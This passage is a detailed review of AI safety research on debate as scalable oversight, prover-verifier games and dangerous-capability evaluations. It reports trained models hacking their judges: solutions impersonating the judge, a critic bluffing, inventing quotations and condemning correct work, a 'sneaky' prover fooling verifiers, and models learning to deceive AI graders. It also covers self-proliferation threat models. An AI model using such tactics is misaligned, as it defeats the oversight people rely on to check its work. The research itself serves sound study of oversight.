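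0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

With q = 0.5, this gives the 60% that the researchers measured. With q = 0.7 it gives 70%, the same as debate, and with q = 0.9 it gives 79%. The real figures would probably be a little lower, because models tend to go wrong on harder questions, where people are easier to mislead. Even so, the same data could favor debate or count against it, depending on how often the consultant is right.

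Open consultancy's higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make it better oversight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares it with *open debate*, in which one AI argues for its preferred answer and another argues against it. AI judges believed a lone consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, so a developer who used the judges' verdicts as rewards would reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In open debate, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

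### Gains when the judge can't see the text

The first tests with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges who hadn't read the whole text one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help them. Later that year, the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and judges still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

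Michael and colleagues got a better result with more skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. They could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations, and the judge decided when to end the debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With GPT-4 in place of human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

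*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found that debate between AIs helped judges on questions from the same collection. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model chose the most persuasive one.

| Judges | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

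More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This suggests that persuasive skill helps the honest side more as long as both sides have it, as debate's supporters would hope.

However, a debater in these experiments could often settle a point by quoting a passage that the judge had no other way to find. Some judges already have all the material and need help understanding it, like an engineer reviewing a pull request. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments therefore included mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but results against direct answering were mixed. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma-7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro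 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article. If a developer can show the judge the evidence, doing so is probably more useful than a debate about it.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, compares debate with open consultancy when no information is hidden from the judge. In debate, a strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend a view it disagrees with. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

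The study doesn't score judges by accuracy, which can make a judge who approves everything look good. It calculates a score called F1 for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

*Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Accuracy is 70%, but F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.41.

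The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. They also read samples of the judges' answers to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
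| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

For debate to help, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was after reading the solution alone. The judge also had to test the critic's claims, for example by working through a suggested counterexample. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without checking who was right.

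Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge could. The difference wasn't explained by debaters being better at checking solutions than at producing them, because this was true of every debater model, including those in the pairs where debate didn't help.

Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, an error that does more harm in training than rejecting correct ones. Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least on code, where adding a second consultant instead of a critic helped judges less than debate did.

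Rebuttals added little. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate at least 94% of the time. A single critique, much like those CriticGPT writes, was enough. This doesn't fit well with the theory, in which each round narrows the dispute to something easier to check. But the debaters hadn't learned to use later rounds well, and the study measured only verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

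Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In every pair, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the results can't show whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. In those three, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own, which suggests that the judge mostly adopted the critic's view. That works well with an honest critic, but nothing in the experiment gave the critic a reason to mislead.

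### People gained, and most AI judges didn't

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported testing people and AI models on facts that few people know. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably also think US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned claim in three short turns. Participants chose between the claims before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic.

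Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

These results are weaker evidence for debate than they might seem. The study analysed 507 human decisions across five conditions, and the percentages imply that only about 90 people were in the main debate group. That group started ten points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, a gap that could easily be chance with groups of this size. Also, 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

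Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined the answers of several people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident answers. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Across the debate and discussion groups, people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, although only 28% were that confident.

The AI judges had mixed results:

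| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The researchers also prompted judges to start with a true or false belief about each topic. In that setup, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

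Carro and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume that what helps people will also help weaker AI judges. This is sensible, since a developer who wants millions of verdicts will have to get most of them from AI. But the study doesn't show that people are better judges of debates. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they started with far higher scores and had much less room to improve.

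### Can rhetoric change the verdict?

Systematic errors by the judge are a danger in theory, and Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for some that a debater could exploit. Their debates were about four detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques:

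- *anchoring*, which uses early information to colour how the judge sees what follows
- *verbosity*, which makes the argument longer
- *fallacies*, such as a false choice between two options
- *jargon*, which makes the argument sound more expert

Each of 369 participants judged one debate. Across all four techniques, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, the side using manipulation would win about 59% of the time.

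The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone. Each estimate used only part of the sample, so the study can't show which techniques work or whether some work better than others.

The 8.6-point figure may overstate the effect of manipulation in a real debate, for two reasons. First, the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them the other way. The figure therefore covers only manipulation that had already worked on an AI, and a typical attempt might do less. Second, and more importantly, the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the fallacy or the empty jargon. Debate relies on opponents to do this, and one who could respond might have reduced the effect.

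Noticing the manipulation may have helped participants resist it. The 88 who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants were asked about manipulation after they gave their verdict, and those who had rejected an argument may have been more likely to call it biased.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could mean that two of the mysteries were easier. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge favoured the second speaker. Developers can largely avoid order effects by having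 both sides write each turn without seeing the other's, and by swapping the order in which judges read them.

### What happens as the debaters get stronger?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well oversight works when the model under supervision is far more capable than its supervisor. They treated debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, and used Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players:

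P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J) / 400))

J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters'. The judge has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal, and a 64% chance if J is 100 points higher than D.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chat replies is better. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises steadily before levelling off. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that a judge doesn't have to keep up with the debaters.

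They then modelled supervision in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With a total gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's replies about 91% of the time. The predicted success rate for debate at that gap was 51.7%.

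A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, so the model predicts almost no benefit from debate at that gap. This projection is rough because each set of questions had only 20 items and the general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart.

### Why the studies disagree

What the judge already knows explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024 using one set of models, so differences between research teams are less likely to be the cause, although the questions also differed.

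It could also explain why people gained more than AI models in Carro and colleagues' study. The debaters knew facts that most participants didn't, but the AI judges probably knew many of them already. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, neither people nor AI judges could have known the answers, and both gained 28 points over answering alone. If debate mainly supplies missing facts, though, a search engine might help just as much. In Recchia and colleagues' work, the few people who only searched the web were as accurate as those who also had an AI's answer.

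Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of the comparison directly by scoring the same consultancies with and without the cases in which the consultant had to argue against its own answer. The May 2026 study shows that debate can beat open consultancy when the judge is an AI. It is still unknown whether people judge better after a debate than after hearing one capable AI argue for what it believes, because Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all assigned the consultant its answer.

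The number of rounds probably doesn't matter for untrained debaters. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, which agrees with the later finding on rebuttals. Short debates are therefore unlikely to explain the failures in 2022.

The effect of the gap in ability between debater and judge is harder to assess. Very weak judges often did worse after a debate, and judges as capable as the debaters had little to learn from them, so debate may work best when the gap is moderate. But researchers have mostly inferred this by comparing models that also differ in knowledge and training, and none of these studies varied only the gap.

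Persuasion seems to help judges find the truth in Khan and colleagues' study and to make that harder in Liu and colleagues'. The two results are compatible because Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, while Liu and colleagues changed one side and gave the other no chance to reply. An experiment in which a skilled opponent can answer the manipulation would show which result is the better guide to debate in practice.

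All of these studies may also have made lying look harder than it is. The 2025 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held. It used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, but if the same is true of factual questions, a model defending a false answer is at a disadvantage even when the truth is no easier to argue. Chat models have also usually been trained to be honest. Rewarding a model for winning debates could remove both handicaps.

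## Does training by debate stop a model from exploiting its judge?

Experiments with untrained debaters test whether a judge reaches better verdicts after a debate. The stronger claim, made in the original proposal, is that rewarding a model for winning debates will make its answers more truthful. Debate could help a judge today and still fail as a training method, because training gives the model many chances to discover what persuades the judge besides the truth. Training could also improve the model's answers while the judge's verdicts get worse, as happened in one experiment.

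### Learning to win an argument

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the first clear success of debate training. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then argued against copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played out the debate from both and trained the model towards the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

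The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was right 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters than with those that had only learned to imitate. A consultant trained without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end of training, the debater was quoting almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant mostly repeated itself. The debater's skill also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultant's did, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

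Having an opponent therefore seems to make empty persuasion less effective, but rebuttal contributed little to this effect. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, and 75% of the time when it read side-by-side arguments for both answers from consultants that never saw each other's work. The researchers also assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model that chooses its own answer would learn to choose the true one.

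### Training the judge as well

In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment the judge stayed the same while the debaters improved. A *prover-verifier game* trains both sides. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on primary-school maths problems, repeating three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns from labelled examples to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
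2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and begin another round.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a labelled example of an error in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new trick. Over several rounds, finding one took more and more training.

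OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a training game meant to make solutions easy for people to check. It reports that training a model only to get correct answers made its solutions long and strange, and that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. After the game, people who had 45 seconds per solution could judge the helpful prover's work about as well as the starting model's, although only a small AI had checked it during training.

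But the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%, while solutions from their version of the ordinary game were right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

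These games still need a trustworthy judge, because the verifier learns from problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing learned on such problems will carry over to others, but they used only one kind of problem. The verifier's size also mattered. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

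### One model as Alice and Bob

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training by debate with no answer key and a judge that never changes. The model they trained belongs to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each problem, similar in style to those in an American high-school maths competition, went through four steps:

1. The model, in the role of "Alice", reasons privately and then writes a solution.
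2. The same model, in the role of "Bob", reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to one, so one can gain only if the other loses. Roughly half of each batch trains the model as Alice and the rest trains it as Bob. The RLAIF baseline drops Bob and is otherwise much the same.

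The researchers' measure of reward hacking, the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the answer key, is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP incorrect ones, and it rejects TN incorrect solutions and FN correct ones. A score of 1 means the verdicts agree perfectly with the key, and 0 means they carry no information.

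Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.52. Later in training, 70 solutions are still correct, but the judge now accepts 68 of them and 25 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 70% to 93%, while the MCC has fallen to 0.25. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal cheating by either role.

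### What debate gained

The MCC declined steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate. Accuracy with debate rose to a plateau and remained there, without the baseline's later drop. The peaks on new problems were fairly close together:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.30% |

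The performance gap recovered, the share of the distance from baseline to ceiling that debate closed, is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This 45% is a share of a small gap, and the reported margins of error imply that the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 15% to 75%. That range is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The ceiling also comes from a single training run.

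The longer-lasting accuracy matters more in practice, but the comparison isn't quite even. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch went toward improving Alice's solutions. Slower training could delay hacking by itself, although it doesn't obviously explain why debate reached an accuracy the baseline never reached.

The solutions give more reason to credit the critic. In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, solutions from late in training didn't show these tricks, though Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

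Simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. In early trials, using critics that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion on that last point in 2026. It imitated training by generating 50 solutions to a problem, with 50 critiques of each, and picking those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, picking the solution the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Picking the most damaging critiques added almost nothing, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. The two results may be compatible, because picking from existing solutions can't teach a model a new trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating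 the judge, whereas a model in training has time to learn how to beat a critic that stays the same. Arcadia's main tests also used only 28 problems.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge, which could normally solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible answer to under fifty words, so that it had to rely more on the debate. They then compared no critic, a critic, and a critic followed by a rebuttal from Alice.

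The weakened judge performed worst with no critic and best with the rebuttal, and the accuracy of Alice's solutions followed the same order. With the rebuttal, her solutions were nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate under the normal judge. In early trials with the normal judge, the rebuttal had not helped. Extra rounds may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge can't check the work alone, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

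The debates were less impressive to read. Bob often bluffed, invented quotations from Alice's solution and put accusations in bold capitals. Alice answered in much the same way. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, but the researchers say they had hoped debate would teach different habits from the ones Alice and Bob showed.

### When the critic exploits the judge

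Bob's bluffing was worse without a limit on length. In early experiments, his critiques grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, Alice gets about the same reward for a right answer as for a wrong one, so she has little to learn from.

The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques longer than a set limit, which they varied from 50 to 150 words. Even at 150 words, Bob occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable. They think players will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrain them. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error in a long proof, or in the log-in change, may take more than 150 words to explain.

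Telling Bob to be honest didn't help. The usual instructions asked Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But Bob was rewarded only for votes against Alice, and it eventually stopped conceding. Training also overrode Alice's instructions, this time for the better. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, accuracy still recovered to about its usual peak.

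Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about Bob's dishonesty because developers would use only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts. But Alice and Bob are the same network, so a developer who deploys Alice deploys a model that training has rewarded for bluffing. The experiment measured maths answers and didn't test whether the model also bluffs in other situations.

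### Why did another team see more hacking?

In 2026, Wells and colleagues also trained a model to solve maths problems and criticise the solutions. In their longer debates, the solver could answer the critique, and the critic then had the last word. Solutions became more accurate, and with a weak judge they improved more than under a single-adviser baseline. After about 50 training steps, however, the judge in the longer debates rejected more and more correct solutions, so its verdicts became much worse. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. Sometimes it began by agreeing with the solution and attacked it only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

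Solutions could improve even under such a judge because the training compared eight attempts at each problem, so only differences in their rewards mattered. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions then go unrewarded, but a correct attempt still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the model keeps moving towards correct answers. Progress stops only when the critic wins so completely that this difference disappears.

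| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself |
| Problems | Hard for the starting model | Mostly within its reach |
| Length of critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, roughly 550 words |
| Last word | Critic, or solver if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
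| Judge's verdicts | Stable for much longer than without debate | Much worse in long debates, especially with the weaker judge |

The easy problems that Kenton and colleagues point to may be part of the cause, but they can't be all of it. A critic facing a solver that is nearly always right has almost no honest way to win. However, the critics in their study also came to dominate on hard problems once the word limit was removed.

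The length of the critiques explains more. Wells and colleagues allowed several times as many words as Kenton and colleagues, who also tested the effect of having no limit. Wells and colleagues attribute the failure to never rewarding the critic for agreeing and to giving it the last word. Kenton and colleagues' basic debate has both features, yet its judge remained reliable, so they aren't enough to cause the failure alone. They may still make it worse, and the late change of sides depends on having the last word.

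The judge's ability probably matters too. Hacking was slower and milder when Wells and colleagues used the stronger judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, studied this without debate by training small models against various judges. A model with half a billion parameters fooled a judge six times its size. A larger model, facing a better judge about five times its size, took 3.5 times as long. Across 12 pairings, the judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were fooled less deeply. This suggests that a judge's skill may matter more than how far it lags behind the model. But only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the model it judged, and 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations properly.

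Testing Wells and colleagues' critics with a 100-word limit would tell us more than comparing the two reports further. Wells and colleagues also ran each method only once. Accuracy was still rising when every run ended, including the baseline, so we can't tell whether it would later have fallen, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

Debate rules that look better in theory may have their own problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, which was designed to handle obfuscated arguments. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

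### Beyond mathematics

A maths problem has one right answer, and a reader can check many of the steps towards it. The engineer may want to know whether the ninety changed files will be easy to maintain, and that question has no single right answer. Bob learned to complain about ambiguous wording in the maths problems, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. The same tactic might work much better on software, because almost any large program has something that a critic could fairly call unclear. Kenton and colleagues expect flattering or merely plausible arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when no objective answer exists.

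Tricks for fooling a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than real skill does. A comment that impersonates the judge can work on any problem, while a geometry technique helps only with some. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. This gap widened far less for the model trained on the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues warn that a small number of hackable tasks could therefore have an outsized effect on a model's behaviour.

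Some evidence from outside mathematics is encouraging. In *RLAC*, Wu et al. (2026) trained a critic together with a model that writes text and code. The text became more factually accurate and the code more often correct, and critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones. However, the method relies on some verification, which is still possible for facts and code.

Nobody can calculate the MCC for a task without right answers, so Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of training. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before deciding earned high marks from a separate "gold-standard" judge by learning to write answers that deceive AI judges. The same answers also scored well on a popular public benchmark that uses an AI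 judge. High marks from a stronger judge could therefore mean that the model is fooling both judges in the same way, so a test of debate on such tasks would also need human experts to mark at least a sample of the answers.

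## How do evaluators test for dangerous capabilities?

A company deciding whether to release a model has to judge what it can do, including things nobody has yet asked of it. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon.

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023 very few tests aimed at risks of that size. Besides separating what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, they described how the results should affect a company's decisions:

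- Before a large training run, the company tests weaker models for early signs of danger, and it keeps testing as training goes on. A worrying result can delay or pause the run.
- The company releases the model in stages, widening access as evidence of its safety builds up. It tests the model again after further training or when it gains new tools.
- A more dangerous model gets stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring.
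- Other developers, outside auditors and regulators learn of important results.

They also suggested testing models that only a company's own staff will use, like the coding assistant that wrote the log-in change.

### One agent evaluation, step by step

An *agent* is a model combined with software that lets it take actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the organisation now called METR, describes an early test of agents in detail.

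The evaluators were concerned about the threat of a model that could keep itself running without human help. It would earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and change its approach when a plan failed. They didn't require the model to be able to escape from its developer, because someone might steal or leak it.

Nobody can safely test all of that at once, so the researchers chose 12 tasks they thought were easier than carrying out the full threat. They reasoned that a model that could do that would solve most or all of the tasks. The simplest task was to find a password in a set of files. A harder one was to install an open language model on a rented server.

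The software passed the model's commands to a computer and returned the results to the model. Three of the four agents could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to fresh copies of the model. A person watched each run, checked any action that would affect the outside world, and sometimes simulated the action's result.

The four agents used versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and each tried every task once, for 48 runs. A person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete, using criteria written for that task. When the task was to list the ten most-read BBC stories, any correct titles from the news homepage earned partial credit.

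The models sometimes refused to continue, writing that they could not complete a task. The person watching then replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan, and the run went on. This makes sense in a test of ability, because someone who stole the model could train the refusals away, but it would ruin a test of the model's inclinations.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they didn't recover when something went wrong. In one run, an agent researched a stranger who shared its target's name and based its next step on that person's details. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of the full threat. They added that the results set no upper limit on the risk from the same models, because better software or further training could produce stronger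 agents.

### How hard did the evaluators try?

*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. Too little of it can make a capable model look harmless. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. Anyone who tested it earlier would have underestimated its ability, however good the test questions were.

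Evaluators can't try every possible improvement to an agent, so METR (2024) proposed a shortcut. The evaluator makes a basic effort to improve the agent, then looks at the remaining failures and asks which ones a little more work would fix. For example, an agent that solves a security problem but submits the answer in the wrong format is much closer to succeeding than one that doesn't understand the problem. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on the evaluator's judgement about what would be easy to fix.

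Developers can now test a variant of the model with reduced safety training, which is a better way to deal with refusals than rewriting sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes using such a variant to test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. In a system card, a developer describes a new model and the tests run on it.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then:

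P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a puzzle 10% of the time will solve it at least once in 12 attempts about 72% of the time. Published scores allow different numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of which measure success on a single attempt, while others allow 8, 12 or 16. The right number depends on the threat, since an attacker can try many times if failures go unnoticed but may get only one attempt if a failure sets off an alarm.

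### Estimating rare successes

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a broader set of tests in 2024 and tried them on the Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (close to the threat that Kinniment and colleagues studied) and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation). The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

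They also wanted to know how likely an agent was to complete a task at which it nearly always failed. Their *milestone method* divides the task into steps. The evaluator starts the agent at each step as if it had already finished the earlier ones, counts how often it succeeds, and multiplies the results:

P(whole task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

If a task has five independent steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An evaluator running the whole task would need 32 runs on average to see one success. Testing the steps separately gives a usable estimate with far less work.

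Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked such estimates on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and compared the success rate with an estimate based on testing each step 100 times. When success required passing every milestone in order, the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. When only the final answer had to be right, it fell outside on seven, and the estimates were consistently too low.

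The milestone method's estimates were too low because agents sometimes reached the right answer without completing all of the evaluator's steps, and the method gives no credit for that. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps had to follow a natural order, which favours the method, so it may do worse on tasks like debugging a large program. The 100 full runs also have sampling error, but chance alone wouldn't make the estimates too low so consistently. Such underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

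A second method from Phuong and colleagues did worse. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and an expert chooses the first one that would help. If the expert picks the action ranked i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by:

1 / (i × (i + 1))

This halves the estimate even when the model's first suggestion is right, so a model that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimated chance of success of about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to how often the agents succeeded.

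Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also mislead when the same hidden factor affects every step. Suppose an agent picks a good strategy half the time and then succeeds at every step, and otherwise fails at every step. Each step tested from a fresh start has a 50% success rate, so the milestone estimate for five steps is about 3%, but the agent will complete the whole task half the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step version of this example.

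### How much can fifty tasks show?

Suppose a model passes 30 of 50 tasks, a score of 60%. Another fifty tasks of the same kind would probably give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set and calculates the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

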